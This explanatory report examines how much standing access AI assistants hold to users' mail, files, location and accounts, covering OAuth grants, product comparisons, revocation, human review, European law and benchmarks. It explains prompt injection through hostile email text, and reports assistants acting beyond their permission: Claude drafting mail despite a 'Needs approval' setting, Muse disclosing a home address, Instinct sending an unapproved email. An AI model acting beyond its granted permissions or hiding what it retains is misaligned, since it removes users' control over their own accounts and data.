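# How much standing access an AI assistant should hold to its user's files, location and accounts

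## What does it mean for an assistant to have access?

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as answering mail or booking a train. The model only takes in and produces text, so it depends on the software around it to do anything with a mailbox or a folder. That software holds the credentials for the user's accounts and makes the requests. An assistant's "access" is the set of permissions this software holds. Whoever designs or installs an assistant has to decide how large that set should be, and whether a permission should outlast the task it was needed for.

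*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a program handles a simple request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software sends the model the request, the recent conversation, a list of available tools and any stored notes about the user, including the user's location, all as text. The model responds with a structured request to use a tool, here a weather service. The software runs the tool and adds whatever it returns to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. The model chooses each action, and the software uses its credentials to carry it out.

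### Three routes to private data

A connector links an assistant to an outside service such as a mailbox or file store. The mail is stored on the provider's computers, and the connector fetches it over the internet with a key that the provider issued. Most such keys use the OAuth standard, which is explained step by step below.

The operating system controls access to files on a laptop and the location sensor in a phone. Phones have long asked the user before letting an app read the location. Desktop computers have traditionally been less strict. A program runs with the rights of the person who started it, so an assistant that can issue commands can often open any document its user can open. The best-known current example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025 that people run on their own machines. Pirch and colleagues describe assistants of this type as working across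 local files, system commands, mail, calendars and other accounts, for which they need the user's account credentials. An assistant can also learn a location without using the sensor, as in the weather example, where it came from a note from an earlier conversation.

The third route is a browser in which the user has already logged in to websites. After a login, a website typically leaves a small file, called a cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with every later request to identify the user. An assistant that controls the browser by clicking and typing acts under that login. The user sees no consent screen, and the website may have no way to distinguish the assistant from the user. The assistant can therefore do roughly what the user can do on each site, although some sites require fresh confirmation for a payment or a change of password.

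### One OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth lets a user allow one service to act on an account at another without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with handing over the password instead. The outside app had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got far more access than it needed, and the user couldn't limit how long the access lasted or which parts of the account it covered. Revoking one app's access meant changing the password, which cut off all the others, and a break-in at any one app exposed everything the password protected. An assistant in a logged-in browser may never see a password, but the complaint about overly broad access still applies.

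Suppose a user wants an assistant to read a Google calendar and to see the names of files in Google Drive, though not their contents. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out the procedure for a program on the user's own computer:

1. The assistant opens a browser window at Google's authorization server, the system that handles consent. The request carries an ID that Google issued to the assistant's developer and the scopes the assistant wants. A scope is a named bundle of permissions, such as "read all mail"; here there are two.
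2. Google checks who the user is and displays a consent screen with the assistant's name and a summary of the scopes. The user can accept both, accept one or refuse. For certain workplace apps and apps marked as trusted, Google skips the item-by-item choice, and the app gets all of its scopes or none.
3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a life of ten minutes at most.
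4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, the digital key that opens the calendar and the file list. Google's sample reply contains an access token with 3,920 seconds to run (a little over an hour), a list of the scopes that the user actually granted, and a second key, the refresh token.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request for calendar entries. Google's calendar service checks the token and answers, without asking the user again.
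6. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token. The user need not be present.
7. The user ends the arrangement by removing the assistant in the account settings. This is revocation. An app can also cancel its own tokens, and cancelling an access token cancels the matching refresh token too.

An ordinary access token is a "bearer" token, which works for anyone who holds it, like a door key. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service cannot tell one permitted use of the token from another. Google lets developers tie the refresh token to a secret stored on one device, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere, but the access tokens Google issues in exchange for it are still bearer tokens.

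An assistant's access can outlast its one-hour access token, because a refresh token lets the app obtain new ones. Google always issues one to desktop programs, and it works until the user revokes it or it expires. Each service decides when its refresh tokens expire. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) notes that the standard has no rule on the matter, only a remark that these tokens are "typically long-lasting". Many services have since shortened their lifetimes, partly because mail and health data seemed too sensitive for indefinite access. Watson's draft, still in progress at the internet's main standards body as of May 2026, would have the service tell the app when the user's permission runs out, so that the app can ask for renewal before it stops working. A service can also issue no refresh tokens, but according to the guide *Access Token Lifetime*,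 an app then can't keep working while the user is away from the screen, which rules out continual syncing.

### Five features of a grant

Any grant of access has at least five features, which a designer can set more or less separately. Saying that an assistant "has email access" leaves most of them unspecified.

*Breadth* is the range of sources the assistant can reach. One token can cover several services, though Google notes that a token for the calendar does not give access to contacts. Breadth also varies within a source. One Gmail scope lets the assistant read a message's labels and headers, including the sender and subject, but not its body.

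*Duration* is how long a permission stays in force. It can differ within a single grant. In Watson's example, a user lets an app identify them indefinitely but access their calendar only for a short time.

*Power* is what the assistant may do with what it reaches: read, write, send, spend or delete. Google's list of Gmail scopes makes fine distinctions between such powers. One scope allows sending mail but not reading it, and another allows only reading. A third allows reading, writing and sending but not permanent deletion, which requires the broadest scope. The scopes can't all be ranked on a single scale of danger. Google puts the send-only scope in its middle tier, "sensitive", and the read-only scope in its top tier, "restricted", where apps face a stricter review. Someone who worries more about forged messages than about snooping would reverse that order.

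*Approval* is whether the user confirms each use. OAuth requires the user's consent only at the start. An assistant shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny an action just before taking it, only if its maker built one. How well a check protects the user depends on where it is enforced. Google's servers enforce scopes, so a token without a sending scope cannot send mail, whatever goes wrong inside the assistant. An approval prompt usually runs in the assistant's software, so someone who steals a copy of the token can use it without triggering the prompt. A written instruction telling the model to ask first is weaker still. Pirch and colleagues observe that only the model enforces such instructions and that later text can override them.

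*Retention* is what the assistant keeps after reading. It may discard a message once it has answered the question, store a copy on its maker's servers, or write a note into a long-term memory that it consults for months. The Gmail scopes do not limit retention, although Google requires a security assessment of apps that store restricted-scope data on servers or transmit it through them. Revoking access does not delete anything already copied. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns users that an app may keep the data they have shared even after they delete the link, and directs them to the app's website to request deletion.

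Two hypothetical assistants have access to the same Gmail account. The first summarizes a message when the user clicks a button. The second runs all day and tries to keep the inbox empty. The mail permissions in the table are real ones that Google offers.

| Feature | Summarizer | Inbox manager |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Mail only | Mail, calendar and contacts |
| Duration | Works only while the user is interacting with it | Works until the user revokes it |
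| Power | View messages | Read, write, send and permanently delete |
| Approval | The user's click starts each reading | None after the consent screen |
| Retention | Discards the text after the summary | Keeps copies and notes on its maker's servers |

Both assistants have email access. Their makers could also combine features from different columns. An inbox manager might hold the same powerful token but still ask before sending each message, or a summarizer might keep every text it has seen without telling the user.

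The difference matters when a hostile message arrives. Prompt injection is text placed in a message, file or web page that an assistant wrongly follows as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of the mailbox as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as untrusted content gaining the user's authority, and notes that the inbox the assistant reads is also a place where strangers can put instructions for it. A stranger who fools the summarizer can get a false summary in front of the user, which may be harmful enough, but one who fools the inbox manager can have mail forwarded or deleted.

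### Standing access and task grants

The usual principle for deciding how much access a program should have is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They offered the principle as a guide rather than an absolute law, and treated a breach as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design.

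The principle of least privilege, which limits a program to the privileges its job requires, is hard to apply to an assistant because it depends on defining the job. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate access control with an airline, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings but may not print the passenger list. An airline can settle those duties in advance, but a general assistant's job can change with each request. "Help me with my life" would require access to almost everything, while "find my hotel confirmation" would require access to only one message.

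These two readings of the job lead to two ways of granting access. Standing access is permission that continues after the task the user first gave it for, until it expires or the user withdraws it. A task grant covers only what one task needs and ends when the task ends.

Standing access suits work that happens while the user is away. Watson mentions travel and task managers that run in the background and depend on the user's calendar or inbox. These services stop working when their permission lapses unexpectedly. But a standing permission remains open even when no task needs it, so a thief could exploit it or the assistant could do harm by mistake. Standing permissions also tend to accumulate, which is known as scope creep.

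Task grants avoid most of this in principle, but OAuth expresses them poorly. Sharma and colleagues use the instruction "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". An ordinary scope tells the bank only that the assistant may make transfers. It doesn't specify the amount, the recipient or that the user wanted just one payment, so it also permits a payment of a different sum to someone else. Sharma and colleagues want authorization that covers exactly the operations in the user's request and leaves no permission in place afterwards. They argue that finer scopes can't achieve this, because some details aren't known when the user gives the instruction. For "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", nobody can fill in the amount until Citi has reported the balance. The user could instead confirm every step with its exact figures, but they expect people to tire of this and switch on automatic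 approval.

Most real designs lie between the two. Google advises developers to request calendar access only when the user presses "Add to Calendar", which ties the request to a task, although the permission can outlast that task. Some Google products offer time-based access, where the refresh token expires on a date the user accepted at the start. The user consents once to the summarizer's mail permission, but the summarizer uses it only when the user opens the tool. The five features can also vary independently, so one assistant can have lasting permission to read a calendar, need approval for each message it sends, and have no way to spend money.

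## What do today's assistants hold, and can it be taken back?

The best-known assistants of late 2026 are closer to the hypothetical inbox manager than to the summarizer. A user connects an account once, and it usually stays connected until the user removes it. The products differ more in what the assistant may do without asking and in what its maker still holds after the user disconnects the account.

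### ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT reaches Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive through connectors, which OpenAI calls apps. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, ChatGPT requests only the Google scopes that its enabled actions need, and in workplace accounts an administrator chooses which actions to enable. This follows the principle of least privilege only loosely, because the scopes cover every enabled action rather than the user's current task. Someone who wants ChatGPT to find one hotel confirmation must grant the access that all of those actions require. The user can disconnect at any time, but until then the connection stays in place, even when OpenAI introduces new scopes.

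An ordinary connection lets ChatGPT look up a user's data when a request calls for it. OpenAI says it does not automatically create a synced index, which is a searchable copy of that data. But if the user has memory on, some of what ChatGPT reads may affect later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever a matching Gmail message arrives. Such a task needs standing access, and it lets a stranger trigger the assistant by sending a matching email.

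Anthropic's Claude connects to Gmail in a similar way and lets the user set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude Cowork, its desktop counterpart, works on files in folders that the user opens to it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether such settings do what they appear to do. They examined five products in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, its agent mode, and Codex, OpenAI's desktop agent. Using accounts created for the study, they connected a test mailbox or a local folder where the product allowed it and asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then revoked the permission and checked whether the assistant had lost it.

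Claude failed the test by creating a draft without asking when draft creation was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. A draft is a mild case, since nothing leaves the mailbox, but the model was sometimes silently making a decision that the setting was supposed to leave to the user. The user could prevent this only by blocking the action altogether.

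Michael and Roesner found no way within Cowork to withdraw its permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and regained it when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could permanently revoke access only through the operating system's controls, where those existed, or by uninstalling Cowork.

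ChatGPT protected the same mailbox very differently in its two modes. In chat mode, it asked before every action that its permission settings covered. In agent mode, it used a remote browser, for which Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions, and opened Gmail freely. A user's cautious settings in chat mode therefore did not protect the mailbox in agent mode. Codex did best on openness. It asked by default, and users could turn automatic review by a model on or off, but only for all the session's tools at once.

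Some of this may already be out of date. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but OpenAI now publishes a guide to approval settings, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The Claude result holds as of July 2026 and the Cowork result as of June. Michael and Roesner warn that these products change quickly and that a model deciding on permissions may decide inconsistently.

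The pattern extends beyond the five products. In *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the survey found overly coarse permissions, missing or deceptive revocation options, and a gap between what users approved on screen and what the system then allowed. Cowork's folder permission is an example of that gap, because its on-screen warning led users to expect that a new task would end the old permission.

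The company that stores the mail can also limit what an assistant can access. On November 24, 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants reach Gmail and its other office products. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could make agents harder to build.

### Gemini

Google's Gemini uses all three routes to private data: connectors, the device and the browser. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying FAQ describe this access. Connected apps supply emails, files, events, photos and videos. On a phone, Gemini can draw on call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps and whatever is on the screen. On a Mac, it can edit and reorganize files in folders the user has connected. For some tasks, it works in a remote browser that holds the user's login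 cookies.

Gemini always collects the user's general location from the device's internet address or from a home or work address in the Google account. It needs permission to get a precise location from the phone, but even if the user refuses, Google Maps or another Google service may still pass Gemini a precise location to fulfill a request. Before storing the location with a chat, Google broadens it to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users.

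Google offers four choices for actions: "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". "Allow for this chat" comes close to a task grant, provided the user starts a new chat for each task. Reading requires less explicit approval. Google tells users that Gemini automatically uses a connected app if one is available, and that some apps work with Gemini from the start. On another help page, Google tells them to mention Gmail, Drive or another Workspace service explicitly in each new conversation. A user who reads both could reasonably be unsure when Gemini will access their Gmail.

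Google has been inconsistent about old permissions when a product grows. Personal Intelligence combines several connected apps to tailor Gemini's answers. When it launched, Google reset earlier connections to Workspace (its suite of mail, calendar and documents) and to Google Photos, so users had to choose again. By contrast, Google tells users that connecting Workspace to its search engine lets every Search service, including Maps, Shopping and Translate, use Gmail at first and later Calendar and Drive. With one click, users agree in advance to let this access expand to sources Google has yet to add.

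### Muse and Instinct

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as an assistant for a person's whole digital life, from the inbox to Instagram. Meta's suggested uses include filling out forms, negotiating on the user's behalf and answering email, according to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* by EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the product. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud. Each user decides how much access Muse gets, but that does not guarantee control over every disclosure. The Guardian reported in September that Muse had given out a user's home address without permission.

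Muse is more unusual for what it keeps about users than for what it can access. Users can open many of its working files. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed its internal instructions and found that it updates its pages on the user every hour. It records relationships, disputes and shared interests, and tries to infer goals that the user has "not said out loud". It also analyzes the day's conversations every night. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute this, and replied that Muse remembers what matters to users so that it can be helpful.

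Meta also keeps some of what Muse learns from each person, such as when its reminders are most persuasive. Muse's instructions require it to remove names and other identifying details before passing these lessons on. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that individual virtual machines do not share data directly with one another. Meta also says its advertising system does not receive the data.

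Instinct, an invite-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, asks for even more access. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) lists email, messaging apps, calendar, device audio, location and the screen. The terms of service cover screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard inputs, and give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" license to store and reproduce users' material and to train models on it. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) reports that the terms also authorize Instinct to enter binding agreements on the user's behalf.

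The email mentioned in the blog's title went out from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who was testing Instinct. She called the message innocuous but disconnected her email anyway, writing that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero". Both reports on Instinct are second-hand. ClawBeat's is a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, and The AI Downside drew on the same article, so their agreement adds little evidence. The evidence for the unapproved email is Stanton's own public post, which establishes that this happened once in a private test but not how often it happens.

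### OpenClaw and the system assistants

OpenClaw has no single list of permissions, since it works with its owner's rights on the computer and any service keys the owner has supplied. The owner's configuration determines how long this access lasts and which actions need approval. To end the access, the owner must delete the program and also cancel any live keys at each service.

Apple and Microsoft build their assistants into the operating system. Under the design Apple presented in 2024, Siri acts inside other apps through functions their developers make available, so each app's developer limits what Siri can do there. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing Windows agents that work under their own accounts, separate from the user's. Windows asks before an agent opens personal folders such as Documents or Desktop, and the user can always allow this, choose to be asked each time, or refuse.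 A separate account has a practical advantage over OpenClaw's usual arrangement because the operating system can distinguish the agent from the user and deny the agent access without denying the user.

### Disconnecting, deleting and forgetting

Users have several ways to take something back from an assistant, and each removes less than a person might expect.

| What the user does | What ends | What remains | Source |
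|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an app permission in ChatGPT | The app's freedom to take the actions concerned | The connection, and access already granted at the other service | OpenAI |
| Disconnects Gmail from Gemini | New reading of Gmail | Mail content in saved chats | Google |
| Deletes saved Gemini activity | The user's saved chats | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years | Google |
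| Turns off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting | The connection to Gmail and the rest of Workspace | Remote browser data; the connection itself returns if the user turns the setting back on | Google |
| Starts a new task in Cowork | Nothing in the old task | The old task's folder permission, if the user reopens it | Michael and Roesner |
| Tells Muse to forget a fact | Muse's own record of it | Possibly the message in which the user shared it | TIME |
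| Disconnects Instinct from Google | Probably new reading of mail | Copies of mail already stored | The AI Downside |

The Instinct row is based on the experience of Claire Vo, a tester who cut off the assistant's access to her Google account and received another summary of her inbox hours later. The assistant told her that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot can invent an account of its own storage, but a report from another tester, Peter Yang, gives it some support. Yang said that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until the company, after public complaints, added a tool for deleting them. The company would have had little reason to add the tool if Instinct had stored no mail. The AI Downside points out that Vo's experience does not prove that Instinct kept collecting new mail. The company later told the Wall Street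 Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously.

Google tells users who want to stop Gemini from using information from a connected app to delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still retrieve the information from an old chat or from the connected mailbox. Deleting the original email may not take effect in Gemini for days.

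Workplaces can also sync documents into ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns administrators that restricting what ChatGPT does directly in an app does not necessarily limit what it retrieves from the synced copy. A company could block ChatGPT from opening a file store and still find the files' contents in its answers.

Users also may not learn that Muse's "forget" command has limits. TIME found an instruction for Muse not to mention that the original message may stay visible in the chat. A person who asked Muse to forget a medical result could reasonably believe it was gone.

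### When people read the mail

Google first connected its chatbot to Gmail in September 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. At the time it promised that content from Gmail, Docs and Drive "is not seen by human reviewers". In *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, O’Shei (2026) accused the company of quietly reversing that promise for personal accounts.

Google's current terms confirm the reversal but do not date it. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, human reviewers see a subset of the connected data that Gemini processes, including summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and files. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Google applies the same terms to AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine. In both cases it advises people not to connect apps that contain confidential information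 they would not want a reviewer to see, which for most mailboxes means not connecting them.

Reviewers see only material that Gemini has already pulled into a conversation. Before outside contractors see it, Google detaches it from the user's account and takes steps to reduce the personal information. O'Shei argues that automated filters routinely miss details such as reservation codes and account numbers, but gives no error rate. Google also trains its models on the summaries and excerpts in this material, but not directly on the inbox. The exception for short emails applies to this training too.

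A user cannot easily keep Gemini connected to Workspace while keeping chats from reviewers who work on improving the service. To exclude future chats from that review, the user has to turn off "Keep activity", and Google then makes Workspace unavailable to Gemini. Temporary chats are exempt from this kind of review, but Google keeps them for 72 hours, and people checking for abuse and other dangers can still see them.

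Google offers organizations different terms. In a 2025 version of its privacy guide for business customers, Google assures them that their content "is not human reviewed", and in October 2026 it still had separate commitments for business, education and public-sector customers. Google can evidently run a mail-reading assistant without routine human review, but whether a person gets one depends on the kind of account they have.

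### People who never agreed

A mailbox contains many emails written by other people. When a reviewer sees an email that Gemini has quoted in full, the person who wrote it may never have used Gemini. That person was not shown the user's consent screen and will not be told if the user disconnects Gemini.

Assistants with memory go further by organizing what they read around people. Muse keeps pages on people its user mentions in chats and people who appear in messages and emails it has read. According to TIME, these pages cover how the user and the contact met, what they quarreled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that people who do not use Muse cannot opt out. A non-user with ten friends on Muse may be the subject of ten separate pages, one held by each friend's assistant.

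Google describes a similar purpose in milder terms. With Personal Intelligence, Gemini draws "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Depending on the settings, it uses Google Photos to infer a user's relationships to the people pictured. Some American subscribers can also connect their contacts, including phone numbers, addresses and birthdays.

An assistant that could not process other people's data would be of little use, since it could not answer a message or arrange a dinner. The objection to using that data is stronger when the assistant keeps a lasting profile. Reading a friend's email to find the time of a dinner helps both people, but keeping a running record of the friend's disputes helps only the user. A sender can reasonably expect the recipient to read a message, and perhaps to search it with software, but it is harder to argue that the sender expected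 a company's computers to revise a character sketch every hour.

### What European law requires

Two principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, apply directly. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimization requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

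How strict the second principle is depends on the first. Suppose a user asks when a flight leaves. If the purpose is to answer that question, one email is enough, and loading a year of correspondence would be hard to justify. If the purpose is to know the user well enough to anticipate needs, almost any email is relevant. The legal requirement to specify a purpose is meant to prevent such broad justifications. In 2013 Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. Nobody has defined precisely how specific the purpose must be for a general assistant, whose selling point is that users need not say in advance what it is for.

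Reusing a user's data needs its own legal justification. Google relies on performance of a contract when Gemini answers a request, and on "legitimate interests" when it uses the information to improve products and models. To rely on legitimate interests, Google must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned, who may object. Google asks for consent for some features, including Memory. Where a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it, so hidden or missing controls for withdrawal would violate the rule.

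The GDPR requires companies, by default, to process only the personal data each specific purpose needs. This limit covers the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can see the data, so it comes close to treating breadth, duration and retention as separate legal questions. The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable data longer than the purpose requires, and a perpetual license like Instinct's could not override that rule for users in Europe. However, it sets no maximum life for an access token, and an unused permission collects no data for these rules to limit.

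Friends and correspondents also have rights, but the private user who exposes their data often has no duties toward them, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant. A company that obtains a person's data from someone else must normally inform that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Companies with millions of users are likely to invoke that exception. Google states that it processes other people's data under its legitimate interests, for instance to summarize an email from a named contact. It offers a form for objections, but correspondents would only know to use it if they suspected that Gemini had read their message.

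### Keeping the data on the device or in a sealed cloud

Technical design can settle some questions that the law leaves to judgment. If the model runs on the user's own phone or laptop, the maker need not receive the mail, and without it has nothing to review, train on or hand over. Microsoft's Recall, for example, takes frequent snapshots of the screen so that the user can search past activity. It analyzes the snapshots on the computer and stores them there in encrypted form. Even if the maker has no copy, the computer now holds a detailed record that did not exist before, and someone who gets into the user's session may be able to search it.

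Users can easily mistake local storage for local processing. OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, but if the owner uses a cloud model, the text of each email it handles goes to that model's provider.

Large models often need more computing power than a phone has. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles the requests a phone can't. The phone encrypts the data for particular servers, which Apple designed to use it only for the request, keep nothing afterwards, and give Apple's own staff no way to look inside. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and the phone won't send data to a server whose software is missing from the public record. The user still has to trust Apple's hardware and the inspectors' skill, but the system requires less trust than a privacy policy, which a company can rewrite, as Google's promise about reviewers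 showed.

Other makers have been slower. Meta told users that later in 2026 it would offer encryption for Muse that even Meta could not unlock, but TIME reported in October that the option was not yet available. Researchers have also paid the question little attention. Only one of the 21 experimental permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed treated the assistant's provider as a possible threat.

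A sealed cloud prevents the company running it from seeing what the assistant reads, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does with its permissions. Even an assistant that runs entirely on a phone can misread a request and send a private file to the wrong person, or follow a hostile instruction hidden in an email. Once the file has left the phone, the seal no longer protects it.

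## What can an assistant do with broad, lasting access that it cannot do without it?

Suppose an airline cancels a nine o'clock flight at five in the morning, while the passenger is asleep. An assistant with standing access to the passenger's mail, calendar and airline account could read the notice within minutes and see that the passenger is due to meet a client at two. It could recall that the passenger avoids connections, book the last seat on a direct flight and write to the client. An assistant that had to wait for permission could not start until the passenger woke up, and by then the seat might be gone. The strongest case for broad, lasting access rests on situations like this, in which the user has not asked for help and could not have listed beforehand every account the assistant would need.

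In the example, the assistant draws on several sources within one task, which requires breadth; uses something it learned on an earlier occasion, which requires retention; and acts while the user is away, which requires duration. Products often provide all three benefits through one lasting connection, so people can easily credit the connection with benefits that a narrower arrangement would also provide. A benefit depends on broad, lasting access only if neither a task grant covering many sources nor a stored note would provide it.

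### Using several sources in one task

Many requests need several sources. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,749 anonymized requests from the online community around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and turned a selection into the 184 tasks of *MYPCBENCH*. The tasks take place on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the office manager in the television series *The Office*. Its 17 web apps imitate services such as Gmail, Chase and Delta, and he is already logged in to all of them. They hold extensive data, including 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 679 calendar events. An agent sees the screen, uses the mouse and keyboard, and can also type system commands. A second model checks the work against a list of criteria, and a task counts as solved only if the agent met them all.

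Of the 184 tasks, 68% involve more than one app. In one, Scott has booked trips to Jamaica and Barbados about four weeks apart and asks whether his credit-card balance allows both. The assistant needs his travel bookings and his bank account to answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models in the June 2026 paper, solved 55.4% of all tasks. It solved 66% of the tasks with a single app and 36% of those with seven or more.

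Newer scores are somewhat higher. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab (2026) report 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.7% for their own model. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list, shows that those runs allowed 200 steps per task, twice the original limit. It also lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1%, up from 29.3% in the original paper, so the same model's score can differ by more than the gap between two generations. These figures don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

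Every agent in the benchmark had full access to all 17 apps. Jang and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with some apps closed or with permissions that expired, so their figures show how many sources people's requests involve but not what standing access adds. The test software also restores the computer to the same starting state before every task, so an agent carries nothing over from one task to the next. These agents would have done equally well if their access to the apps had started and ended with each task.

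The sample probably also overrepresents tasks that need wide access, because people in the OpenClaw community have already chosen an assistant that works across their machines and accounts. A more cautious public might more often ask for things that need only one source.

Brief access can be enough even for the tasks that seem to require long acquaintance with the user, such as working out what Scott usually tips on food delivery. The delivery service keeps his old orders, so an assistant with ten minutes' access can read years of them. Opus 4.6 solved 82% of the 11 tasks of this kind, starting afresh each time.

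A harder problem with task grants is that someone must set their limits before anyone knows where the work will lead. On the simulated computer, one trip to Philadelphia left traces in the lodging app, the airline, the bank, the calendar, the mail, the chat and the browser history. Sorting out the trip's expenses could lead to any of them. A task grant can start wide, which exposes a lot for as long as it lasts, or it can grow as the work proceeds, which requires more approval prompts.

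Extra access does not always improve the result. When the Qwen Team gave its model a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard, the average task took 49 turns instead of 64, but the model's benchmark score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. An older Qwen model dropped from 51.6% to 41.8%. The team attributes the drops to the models not yet having learned when to switch between the two interfaces. The test added tools rather than private data, so it is only indirect evidence about mailboxes, but it shows that an assistant can do worse with more options.

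Personal content can make tasks harder for an assistant. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled the same phone apps with content suited to different users and gave six agents matching tasks. The share of intermediate goals the agents reached was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that look the same for everyone. They often picked the wrong item from the user's list. All six were fairly small open models, and extra training reduced the problem, so leading assistants may not show a gap of the same size.

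### Remembering from one task to the next

An assistant that remembers earlier sessions can save its user a lot of explaining. *π-BENCH* (2026) measures this with 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works through 20 sessions with the agent, one task per session, in a shared folder of project files. The opening requests deliberately omit some requirements. For example, a user may ask for a document without mentioning the file format and naming convention they agreed on with the agent in an earlier session. The 100 tasks contain 524 such unstated requirements.

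The benchmark gives two scores. Proactivity is the share of unstated requirements that the agent either meets unprompted or draws out with a targeted question. Completeness is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. If the agent does neither for a requirement, the simulated user eventually supplies it, which lowers the agent's proactivity score but still lets it finish the work properly.

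To find out what the earlier sessions contributed, the researchers took groups of two or three linked tasks and ran only the last task in each group. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 61.9% to 52.1%. Across the three models compared, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by only 2.5, so without the history users had to say more, but the assistant did nearly as good a job.

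The loss in completeness was small partly because the simulated user always supplies what is missing. A real user may forget, or may be asleep when the airline cancels a flight. Even so, the experiment removed earlier conversations and their results, and did not change anyone's account permissions. A short note of the user's preferences would probably restore much of what the agents lost, and an assistant can keep that note after its access to the mailbox ends. Notes also carry risks, as Meta's hourly updated pages on Muse users show, but a user can read and correct a page of preferences far more easily than a copy of ten years' mail.

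An assistant that can see its user's history can fill in details that a request leaves out, though it may need only a small part of that history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates an iPhone with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events in its owner's life. It tests agents on 130 requests with missing details, varying how much of the log they can see. For "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", an agent can identify the restaurant from the log, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. On the choices that history could settle, the open model Qwen3.8-27B rose from 35% to 63% when given the 50 events most relevant to the request. Giving it the full log did not improve the score beyond that.

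The 50 events are less than 2% of the log, but a program had to search all 3,051 events to find them. A user can grant the assistant less access if the phone or the mail provider runs that search and hands over only the results. If the assistant's own servers run it, they still need access to the whole log, even if the model sees only the 50 events.

More history also made agents worse at asking for information they needed. As Qwen3.8-27B was given more of the log, it asked fewer questions, and the share of user-only details it obtained by asking fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. At least one of these details, which only the user could supply, appeared in 58.5% of the tasks. Past bookings, for example, don't show how many people are coming to dinner tomorrow. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions before starting work, the share of tasks it got entirely right rose from 39.2%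 to 53.8%, although many of the extra questions were unnecessary.

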